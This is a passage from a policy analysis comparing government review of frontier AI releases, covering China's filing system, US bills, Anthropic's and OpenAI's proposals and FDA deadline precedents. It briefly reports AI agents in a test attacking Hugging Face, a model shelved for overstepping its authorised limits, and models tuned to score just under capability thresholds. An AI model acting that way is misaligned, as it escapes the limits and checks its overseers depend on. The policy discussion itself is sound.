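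The interim measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. A separate rule on filing algorithms gives officials 30 working days once the paperwork is complete, but it doesn't cover the whole review of a generative AI service. Chinese lawyers commonly advise clients to allow several months.

The available figures measure the wait only indirectly. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August, 168 days later, but the measures that created the formal process were in force for only the last 16 of those days. By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 filed services, 238 of them added that year, or about 20 a month. The system can evidently handle many applications, but the count leaves out companies that were still waiting or had given up.

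The measures don't apply to research or to services that the public in mainland China can't use. A company that builds an app on a model somebody else has already filed generally needs a simpler local registration instead of the full process. If a provider breaks the rules after launching a service and doesn't correct the problem, officials can suspend the service.

### The United Kingdom, and a US bill to stop untested models

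UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model, delay a launch or order a fix, so it depends on developers' consent. Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not passed such a law.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a much stricter system for the United States in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and hand over information on request, including the models' weights. Any company that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million for each day of the violation.

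The bill would require developers to cooperate with testing, but it doesn't specify what happens after a bad result. The department would report how likely a model was to cause a serious incident, including a loss of control. The bill sets no score that the model has to reach and no deadline for finishing the test. A developer that had joined the programme and supplied everything officials asked for could argue that it was free to launch, even after a worrying report. Officials might reply that the developer has not finished taking part until the test is complete, in which case a slow test would delay the launch.

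*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what models are permitted to do and controlling their deployment. The report, which the World Internet Conference published with contributions from many Chinese companies and institutions, recommends setting capability thresholds before release when the possible harm is widespread and hard to reverse.

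| System | Who decides on the launch | Deadline for officials to decide | Strongest consequence | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, unless the Commission intervenes | None for an evaluation or a requested measure | Withdrawal or recall, and a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Court of Justice of the European Union |
| California's SB 53 | The developer | None, because there is no official review before launch | A penalty of up to $1 million per violation | State courts |
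| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | The developer | None, because there is no official review before launch | A penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation | State courts |
| China's filing system | The CAC, for public services it requires to file | None in the interim measures | No public launch, or suspension of the service | No special procedure in the interim measures |
| UK AISI | The developer | None | None in law | No binding decision to appeal |
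| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (proposed) | The developer, if it takes part in federal testing | None for finishing a test | A ban on release without taking part, and at least $1 million a day | No special procedure in the bill |

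## The procedures developers have asked governments to adopt

In February 2024, developers asked the UK government for information about its tests. By the end of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for rules that would bind every leading developer, and Anthropic had drafted a procedure that would let a government block a release. Other large developers have been less specific, and some people in the industry object to giving a regulator that power.

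### From compulsory tests to a power to block

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for compulsory testing in November 2024 at a summit the US government hosted in San Francisco. He said that nobody could verify whether companies followed their own safety policies, and that pressure from the public and employees would not be enough. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024), he also wanted the requirements to stay "flexible" because the technology was changing fast.

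In 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a national transparency standard and opposed a Senate draft that would have stopped states from passing AI laws for ten years, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. Anthropic also supported California's disclosure law, SB 53.

By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. In an essay on 10 June, he compared frontier models to aircraft and wrote that their release should be "blocked or reversed" if they did not meet high safety standards, as Turan (2026) reported in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework alongside the essay.

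Two days later, the US export order took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

OpenAI published its federal framework eight days before Anthropic's. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the main difference is that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including definitions of its thresholds and organisations to do the assessments, does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

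### Anthropic's framework of June 2026

Anthropic (2026) wrote its framework mainly for the US federal government. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. It deals with four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

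Anthropic has used the revenue threshold to answer a complaint that such rules favour large firms. In October 2025 David Sacks, then an adviser to President Trump, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or using regulation to hold back smaller competitors. Amodei replied that SB 53 applied only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*.

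The threshold protects start-ups but not medium-sized challengers. If compliance cost every company $10 million a year, a developer just above the threshold, with revenue of about $500 million, would spend 2% of its revenue on compliance, while one with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.02%. A young company with no sales would also have to comply if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research.

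Developers would have to test their models for the four risks and publish the results. They would also publish a safety framework, a system card for each significantly more capable model and a risk report every six months. They would report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days.

Within six months of the law taking effect, each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models, question its staff and publish a review. It could criticise the company freely as long as it did not reveal confidential information.

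Anthropic offered several options for what should happen next. In the most detailed one, an agency could act if it found one of four violations:

1. The developer did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not independent enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards on.

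The third violation could have a large effect on current practice, since outside testers have sometimes had access to a model for only a few days. An agency that considered this too short could seek a penalty without proving that the model was dangerous.

The agency could seek a fine, or stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model that customers already use. Anthropic suggested requiring the agency to seek these remedies in court. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

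Anthropic also suggested that the agency should not act on its own assessment of the risk. If government testers found a universal jailbreak but the independent evaluator considered the remaining risk acceptable, the agency could block the model only by showing that the evaluator lacked time, access, qualifications or independence. This would protect a developer from an official who dislikes the company, but it could also force the government to ignore the best evidence it has.

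The framework is less strict about timing than Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests. Regulators certify an aircraft before it carries passengers, but the framework doesn't require the evaluator to examine each new model before launch. If an evaluator reviewed a company's risk report in January and the company launched a model in February, the next review might not come until July.

Anthropic publicly asked Congress not to let the federal rules replace state law unless those rules were at least as strong as its own proposals, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Compliance also would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law, so a company could pass every review and still have to pay for harm its model caused.

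### The draft bill reported in October

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar came close to proposing a bill on advanced AI in July 2026. Disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Punchbowl's sources, as relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*. Anthropic reportedly wanted companies to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

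On 16 October Politico reported that Anthropic had quietly shown lawmakers its own draft bill. A company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the proposals in the June framework. However, the reported terms are narrower than the framework in some respects and much more specific about who could stop a model.

Under the proposed harm threshold, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Automated research, the fourth risk in the June framework, is not on the reported list.

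California's SB 53 uses the same figure of 50 people, but to help define which risks a developer must assess and disclose. The draft bill would use it to limit which models the government could stop.

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* called the proposal lax and its conditions narrow. The experts it quotes spoke before the bill became public, so their remarks are about company incentives in general. Anthropic replied that the proposal's terms were "sensible policies" it had been advocating since June.

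The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the numbers. Making a biological weapon could take months, so a company could argue that the danger was not imminent even if its model gave a terrorist decisive help. The reported terms also specify how large the harm must be, but not how likely. A model with a 1% chance of causing 1,000 deaths might meet the standard, while one almost certain to cause 40 deaths would not.

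A high threshold protects developers from a shutdown over a minor jailbreak, and Anthropic saw the Fable 5 order as that kind of shutdown. But Anthropic also sells the models that a lower threshold would make easier to block, so lawmakers have reason to get advice from someone else on where to set it.

Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratories could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Truthout objected that this creates a conflict of interest.

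The condition on payment rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator that wants to be hired again still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. Anthropic had warned of this danger in June, calling it "evaluator shopping". It suggested that agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that an industry fund could pay them. The reported terms of the bill include none of these protections.

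The FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill, is somewhat stricter. It provides for licensed verification organisations (*The FRONTIER Act*, 2026, Rep. Trahan's office website). According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would also have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether the auditors remain independent of the industry.

An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. Commerce could then ask a judge on the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend the model. No other department, agency or official could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

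This would stop the National Security Agency or a White House office from ordering a suspension, but not necessarily from making a request, as two White House offices did with GPT-5.6. The effect on export controls is also uncertain, because the bureau that issued the Fable 5 order belongs to the Commerce Department and the reported ban covers only other agencies. Unless the bill also required Commerce to get a court order before acting, the department might still be able to send another letter.

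### An imagined finding under the bill

Suppose a registered evaluator starts testing a model on day 0, and the developer plans to launch it on day 30. The evaluator finds a jailbreak that lets a beginner shut down hospital computer systems.

| Day | What happens | Time limit in the reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator starts its assessment | None |
| 5 | It discovers the jailbreak | No duty to report yet |
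| 20 | It completes the assessment and concludes that the risk is imminent | None |
| 23 | Last day for it to tell Commerce | 72 hours from completion |
| 23 to 30 | Commerce decides whether to go to court, and a judge considers the case | None for either |
| 30 | The developer's planned launch | None |

The evaluator's 72 hours to report to Commerce start when it finishes the assessment, not when it discovers the problem. If it reported on the last day allowed, Commerce would have seven days to study the finding, prepare a case and obtain an order. If the 72 hours had started at the discovery, Commerce would have known by day 8 and had 22 days. An evaluator could report sooner, but a client that paid it might prefer that it wait.

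In court, Commerce would have to show that an attack was foreseeable and imminent, and that it could injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer could reply that other models already gave attackers the same help, or that it would detect and ban anyone who tried to use its model for an attack. If the judge had not ruled by day 30, the developer could legally launch the model, but with a government warning on record.

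The developer might instead fix the jailbreak by day 25. If a retest confirmed the fix, Commerce would probably no longer have a case. But the reported terms do not mention retests or say how a developer could get a court-ordered suspension lifted.

The case would end much earlier if the estimated harm were slightly lower. If the evaluator expected an attack to injure 30 people and cost $300 million, the finding would be below both limits. If the same jailbreak made five such attacks likely, together they would injure 150 people and cost $1.5 billion, but the reported terms do not specify whether to add them up.

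Under these rules, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online in June while a judge considered the evidence from Amazon's researchers. That would have spared customers the disruption but given attackers more time to use any serious weakness.

### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of development. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that Democrats were about to take over both houses of Congress in January, which could revive stalled AI legislation.

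Developers would have to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally and when they release it. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that regulators would have to follow a clearly defined procedure.

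"Unacceptable" is a much looser standard than the one in the draft bill. It could cover a serious risk that was not imminent, or one that threatened fewer than 50 people. This would give officials more freedom to act early but make their decisions harder for developers to predict.

Covering internal use also fills a gap, because a rule limited to public releases would not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents that OpenAI was running in a test. The draft bill reportedly refers to a model's "release or use", so it is unclear whether a judge could stop a training run.

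Amodei also wanted officials to block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless their safety has improved to match. A qualified agency such as CAISI would set the thresholds, and he did not propose any numbers. He preferred capability thresholds to a limit on computing power.

The speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement. After training a much more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The developer could still sell the model during the wait if it met the other requirements. An agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt.

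The wait is meant to give researchers time to study a model before it helps design another. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic was improving its models at certain tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with help from AI. Anthropic has begun testing a voluntary 14-day wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and paused the general release of new frontier models.

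Anthropic described its voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which is one reason Amodei wanted a law. He argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignores the rules could endanger the public.

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that Amodei had written pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also argued that rules aimed only at laboratories with "armies of lawyers" would let established companies write them and shut out everyone else. The June framework's court proceedings and limits on the agency partly address the first objection. The framework addresses the second less well, because a start-up has to cross the $500 million threshold to compete with the leaders.

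Others thought the proposals were too weak. Representative Greg Casar has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that society "must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Amodei rejects a ban because he believes authoritarian states might build such systems first and that companies can build them safely.

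In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi supported most of the principles but doubted they would change much in practice, since the big laboratories already test their models and let outsiders do so. He wanted Amodei to explain how a bad result would lead to consequences, and how officials would stop a company from writing a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. He also thought the evaluators now working inside the laboratories had not received the full employee-like access the companies had promised.

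### OpenAI's position

OpenAI has been less specific about procedure. In June, it accepted the White House's limits on GPT-5.6 and objected only to making them the long-term default. On 9 September, Reuters reported that the company was pushing for mandatory national safety rules.

On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, with limits that could loosen as safety techniques improve. They also proposed that developers be required to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

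OpenAI favours basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and a lower number means better prediction. It is the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to each word that actually comes next. If that average is one in ten, the perplexity is 10, and if the average rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5.

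A developer can calculate perplexity quickly and track it during training, so it could provide early warning that a model is approaching a threshold. But perplexity depends on the text used and on how a model divides that text into units, so companies would have to agree on a common method. Perplexity also measures general ability, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how well they hack computers, especially if one company had trained its model to hack.

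For the first threshold, OpenAI wants the main test to be whether people can still monitor the model, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. OpenAI did not name a body to decide whether a developer had passed. Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

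OpenAI had a practical reason to want common standards. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories were being as careful, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A rule that applied to every laboratory would remove that disadvantage.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and open-weight developers

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support when Amodei first called for a slower pace in September. Supporting a slower pace does not necessarily mean supporting a law that lets officials block a model. Common Dreams judged Amodei's November proposals more detailed and explicit than those from Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI. Google has kept up its pace, releasing four Gemini 4 frontier models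 between mid-October and 18 November.

The outside audits that Google, Meta and xAI accepted when they signed the White House accord in September are voluntary. Scripps News pointed out in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei's request for mandatory tests and for rules on internal models goes beyond the accord.

Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, may have resisted a federal review earlier in the year, but the evidence is weak. TensorFeed, a little-known news site, reported that the administration pulled its draft executive order in May after calls from both men and from David Sacks. The report does not describe their objections, so it does not show that Musk or Zuckerberg opposes every kind of review.

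Developers of open-weight models have more to lose from a release gate. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, officials would have to decide before release, when they have the least evidence about how people will use the model. Cautious officials might hold back open-weight models that they would have allowed as closed ones.

This would help Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, because cheaper open-weight models compete with theirs. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, found the timing of the calls for a slowdown suspicious. Both thought many of the companies' safety concerns were genuine. A self-interested proposal can still be a good one, but their criticism is a reason to look closely at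 who would escape each rule and who would be burdened by it.

### How the proposals compare

The table uses the reported terms of the draft bill and of Amodei's November proposals.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | Draft bill (October) | Amodei (30 November) | OpenAI (30 November) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of risk | Significant risk of catastrophic harm with safeguards on, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | Unacceptable risk, or a capability threshold passed without matching safety | A capability threshold passed without sufficient safeguards |
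| Burden of proof | The agency, which must show a listed violation | Commerce, which must persuade a judge | The developer at a capability threshold, otherwise unspecified | The developer |
| Decision maker | An agency or a court | A federal judge in Washington | A regulator | Unspecified |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None reported | None reported | None |
| Disclosure of evidence | Published risk reports and independent reviews | Developers disclose test findings, with no reported rule on the government's evidence | Public reports of serious incidents | None specified for a disputed decision |
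| Appeal | Expedited review by a court | No special procedure reported | No special procedure reported | None specified |
| Equal treatment | The same standards for models with equivalent capabilities | No rule reported | The same rules for frontier companies, with smaller ones exempt | Consistent application of shared standards |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it was when UK AISI could not verify OpenAI's final fix for GPT-5.5. Under the draft bill, Commerce would probably lose such a case and the developer could launch. Under OpenAI's principle, a developer whose model had reached a threshold would have to wait until it could show that the safeguards worked. Anthropic's framework falls in between, because the agency could act if the testers had too little time or access, but not just because a result was uncertain.

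A court case would give a developer more chance to answer the government's evidence than Anthropic had in June. But some of that evidence might be classified, and the reported terms do not specify how much of it the developer could see. Limited access to evidence would also make the June framework's promise of equal treatment hard to enforce, because a company that suspected officials of favouring a competitor would need to know how they had judged the competitor's model.

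## Predictability for firms and discretion for regulators

None of the proposals from Anthropic, Amodei and OpenAI sets a deadline for the government's decision. A regulator can set in advance how long it has to decide, what happens if it misses the deadline, which results count as too dangerous, and what officials may do about them. Each of these rules makes a launch easier to plan but leaves the regulator less free to respond to a risk nobody foresaw. American officials who review drug trials, mergers and foreign investments have worked under such rules for decades.

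### The deadline

A fixed deadline lets a developer promise customers a launch date and schedule engineers to fix problems, but it gives the regulator less time to follow up on surprising results. UK AISI planned to test for longer when early results looked worrying, and a strict deadline would cut those tests short.

US merger law sets a deadline that officials can pause. Companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait. Under the U.S. Code (2017), the wait ends 30 days after the agencies receive the notification, or 15 days for a cash offer to a company's shareholders. The agencies can end it early if they have no objection. They can also suspend it until the companies supply more information, according to the FTC's summary of the law, and then normally have another 30 days.

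The clock for AI testing could stop while the developer fixes a fault. Suppose officials have 30 days and report a weak safeguard on day 10, and the developer needs 14 days to fix it. If the clock keeps running, officials have six days left when the fix arrives on day 24, one day too few for a seven-day retest. If the clock stops during the repair, they still have 20 days left and can finish the retest on day 31. The developer loses its guaranteed launch on day 30, but it controls how long the pause lasts.

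Officials could abuse their power to stop the review clock by asking for information they don't need. A law could limit how often they stop the clock and require them to name the fault or the missing evidence each time.

Merging companies can also restart the clock by withdrawing their notification and filing again. The FTC's *Premerger Notification; Reporting and Waiting Period Requirements* lets them avoid a second fee only if they refile during the first waiting period and before the agencies demand more information. A company might do this when officials are nearly finished, accepting a few more weeks of review to avoid a long investigation. An AI developer could do the same if safety testers needed a little more time.

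Foreign investment review has separate time limits for easy and difficult cases. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments, has 45 days to review a deal and normally another 45 if it decides to investigate. If the case goes to the president, he has 15 days to decide. An AI regulator could similarly set a short period for automated tests and a longer one for models with worrying results. Developers would know the longest possible wait, but not which period would apply to them.

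### What happens when the time runs out

A deadline for officials to decide is of limited use if nobody knows what happens when they miss it. The default rule could let the developer launch or require it to keep waiting.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses both rules at different stages. A company or institution that wants to test a new drug on people first files an investigational new drug application. Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", which delays a planned trial or suspends one already under way.

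Once the FDA has imposed a hold, the sponsor can no longer go ahead just because the agency hasn't answered in time. The FDA must answer within 30 days of receiving a complete response to its concerns, but even if it misses that deadline, the hold stays in place until the agency lifts it.

This combination would suit AI releases. If testers reported nothing serious by the deadline, the developer could launch, so an understaffed agency wouldn't delay the release. After a serious finding, the developer would have to wait for officials to accept the fix.

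Each default rule also affects how officials behave. If a developer can launch when the agency doesn't respond, an agency that is short of time may miss a danger, or impose a hold just to gain time. If the developer has to wait for a response, officials have little reason to hurry. FDA clinical holds had risen by 36% since 2014, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018), but the increase alone doesn't show that reviewers were using holds to gain time, because the number or quality of applications may also have changed.

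Congress addressed part of the delay problem by requiring the FDA to answer sponsors within 30 days, a duty the agency added to its rules in 1998 (FDA, 1998). But the 30 days start only when the sponsor's response is complete, so a sponsor could wait weeks before learning that the FDA considered it incomplete. In 2018 the agency set a time frame for telling sponsors about such gaps. An AI law would need the same level of detail, since developers and testers could easily disagree about whether a fix was ready for a retest.

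Permission by default doesn't have to be permanent. When the waiting period for a merger ends, the companies can complete the deal, but the government can still challenge it later. An AI regulator would need a similar power, because somebody may discover a serious jailbreak after a model has passed its review.

### The risk threshold

A published threshold lets a developer test its own model against it months before the official review. It also prevents the regulator from acting on a model that scores just below the threshold but worries officials for another reason.

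*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains why many governments use training computation as a threshold for closer scrutiny. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use before training starts. A limit on dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but people often discover those capabilities only after training or even release. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can still present very different risks, so a computing threshold works better for deciding which models to test than which to block.

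For drug trials, the FDA relies mainly on a written standard rather than a score. It can hold a trial if participants would face an "unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury". The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives sponsors examples of such risks. One is a product whose impurities suggest a health hazard. Another is a plan to give all participants a drug at the same time, even though the drug has a high potential for an unpredictable, acute reaction.

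An AI regulator could do the same by publishing examples of findings that would justify a hold, such as a jailbreak that lets a beginner attack a hospital's computers, while keeping its test questions secret. Developers would have less certainty than a numerical threshold would give them, but they would find it harder to design a model that only just passes.

The FDA can also put a trial on hold because the application contains too little information to assess the risk. UK AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards. Under a similar rule, officials could have delayed the model's launch until they finished the retest, without claiming that it was dangerous.

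### The list of consequences

If a law lists the possible consequences of a bad result, a developer can estimate what each would cost, but the regulator gives up responses that aren't on the list. Belfield suggests that regulators who aren't satisfied with a model's safety could require more tests, stronger protections around its use, or further training. These options are more useful than a choice between approval and a ban because they match the fixes a developer can make.

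The FDA can limit a hold to particular studies. It can also end the whole research programme, but it normally has to propose this in writing and give the sponsor 30 days to correct or explain the problem. If the FDA rejects the sponsor's explanation, the sponsor can request a hearing. When there is an immediate and substantial danger to health, the FDA can end the programme at once and offer the hearing afterwards.

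Even this detailed list leaves room for judgement. The FDA commissioner can put some less rigorously designed studies on hold solely because they would not be in the public interest. An AI law could likewise set fixed responses to common findings and reserve a broader power for emergencies, with an expiry date for any emergency order.

The drug rules also separate advice from orders. Unless the FDA issues a hold, the sponsor of a trial doesn't have to act on the agency's comments. OpenAI had no such assurance that it could decline when two White House offices asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

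### Whether deadlines lead to worse decisions

The FDA's deadlines for deciding whether new drugs can be sold have produced the best-known evidence on this question, though researchers still dispute it. These deadlines are separate from the 30-day rule for starting a trial. Under a 1992 law, drug companies paid fees for reviews and the FDA accepted targets for finishing them. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

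In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter and his co-authors Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* comparing drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before its deadline with drugs it had approved at other times. Of the near-deadline drugs, 14% later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The rate for the other drugs was 3%.

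The FDA said it couldn't reproduce those numbers, Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures, for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005:

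| | Drugs | Original rate of safety problems | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved near the deadline | 88 | 14% | 15% |
| Other drugs | 226 | 3% | 5% |

The corrected rate was about three times as high for near-deadline drugs as for others, down from nearly five times in the original study. But the rates are based on only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors can change the result noticeably. The two sides seem to have disagreed about which approvals were close to the deadline. An FDA official said the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before it, whereas the study put only 28% in that group.

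The pattern may have another explanation. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue about doubtful ones until the deadline. The doubtful drugs would then have more safety problems later, even if the deadline had no effect on anyone's judgement.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question using data from a longer period and statistical matching to compare similar drugs. They again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Records from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadline pressure may have cut short the final discussions, when officials decide how to warn doctors and patients about risks.

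A plausible reason, according to the paper, is that everyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, and the agency may lose money as a result, while the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear. Deadlines could still do more good than harm, the paper adds, if patients benefit enough from getting drugs sooner.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed the 2012 paper in a reply. Nardinelli wasn't a neutral reviewer, because he had answered the original study as an FDA economist. According to their summary in *Time Enough for Safety*, the 2012 analysis contained data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected for these, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Deadlines could still be harmful, because a real effect is hard to detect when serious safety problems are rare.

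The evidence that officials make many decisions just before a deadline is stronger, because an FDA official described the same pattern. An AI regulator should expect this too, and could set an earlier internal deadline for testers to report serious findings.

### Why AI models are different from drugs

The FDA's 30-day rule covers the start of a supervised drug trial, often with a small number of volunteers. Reviewing a drug for general sale takes much longer. Releasing a model to the public is closer to general sale, so the 30-day rule is a better precedent for a staged release to a few trusted partners than for a public release.

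A drug's active ingredient normally stays the same after approval, while a developer may update an AI model or its filters several times in a month. A regulator would soon be overwhelmed if it restarted its review after every update, but it might miss a dangerous change if it ignored updates. It would need to define which changes require a new test.

Drug reviewers mainly study harm to the people who take the drug. With AI, most of the people at risk may never have used the model, and attackers look for ways around its safeguards. A company can also recall unused drugs, but not downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

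The FDA has also reviewed hundreds of drugs and can compare its decisions with later patient outcomes. Government testers have examined far fewer frontier models, so officials have much less evidence for setting an AI threshold.

### The case for discretion

A regulator can write rules only for risks it has thought of. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for predicting how people might misuse AI are immature, especially because a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it.

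Events in 2026 support this concern. The US executive order covers models according to their hacking ability, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model overstepped its authorised limits. A fixed hacking threshold would give officials little help with a model that has average hacking skills but often ignores instructions.

Developers can also aim for a published limit rather than for safety. If the limit is 50% on a set of hacking exercises, a company could train its model to do slightly worse on those exercises and score 49%, while leaving it just as useful to a real attacker. Keeping the questions secret makes this harder, but a company that submits several models may learn where the limit is from the government's reactions.

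Some evidence has to stay secret. If officials learn that a model can exploit a flaw in military equipment, publishing that finding could help an enemy use the flaw before engineers fix it. A rule that let officials act only on public evidence would prevent them from using some of their most important information.

### The case against discretion

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that officials have gained broad power over AI companies without clear limits. No public threshold restricts when they can act, and they don't have to publish their reasons. It is also unclear which agency decides whether a company has kept its commitments. A president could therefore punish a company for its politics and call the decision a safety measure. Cato's example is a company whose model the government considers "too woke". The institute regards much AI use as speech that the US Constitution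 protects, so it sees this power as a threat to free expression as well as to business.

Cato overstates its case when it writes that companies have no way to take the government to court. Legion sued over the Fable 5 order, and Lutnick cited two specific legal powers for the order. Still, a judge has difficulty testing a decision that officials haven't explained. The government has also refused to release its review framework, which makes it even harder for a company to show that officials treated it differently from a competitor.

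Broad discretion can also lead companies to obey requests that have no legal force. Cato calls this "jawboning" and argues that companies may sign nominally voluntary agreements because they fear sanctions. The government then never has to defend the request in public. Broad discretion could also make companies less willing to report safety problems. A developer has less to fear from reporting a jailbreak if it knows the report will lead to a seven-day retest than if it might suddenly lose its whole product.

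Officials can act quickly even when rules limit their discretion. The FDA's rules list the permitted grounds for a clinical hold and name the kind of official who decides, yet the agency can impose one by telephone. In an emergency, it can impose the hold without first trying to settle the problem with the sponsor.

### Reasons, evidence and appeals

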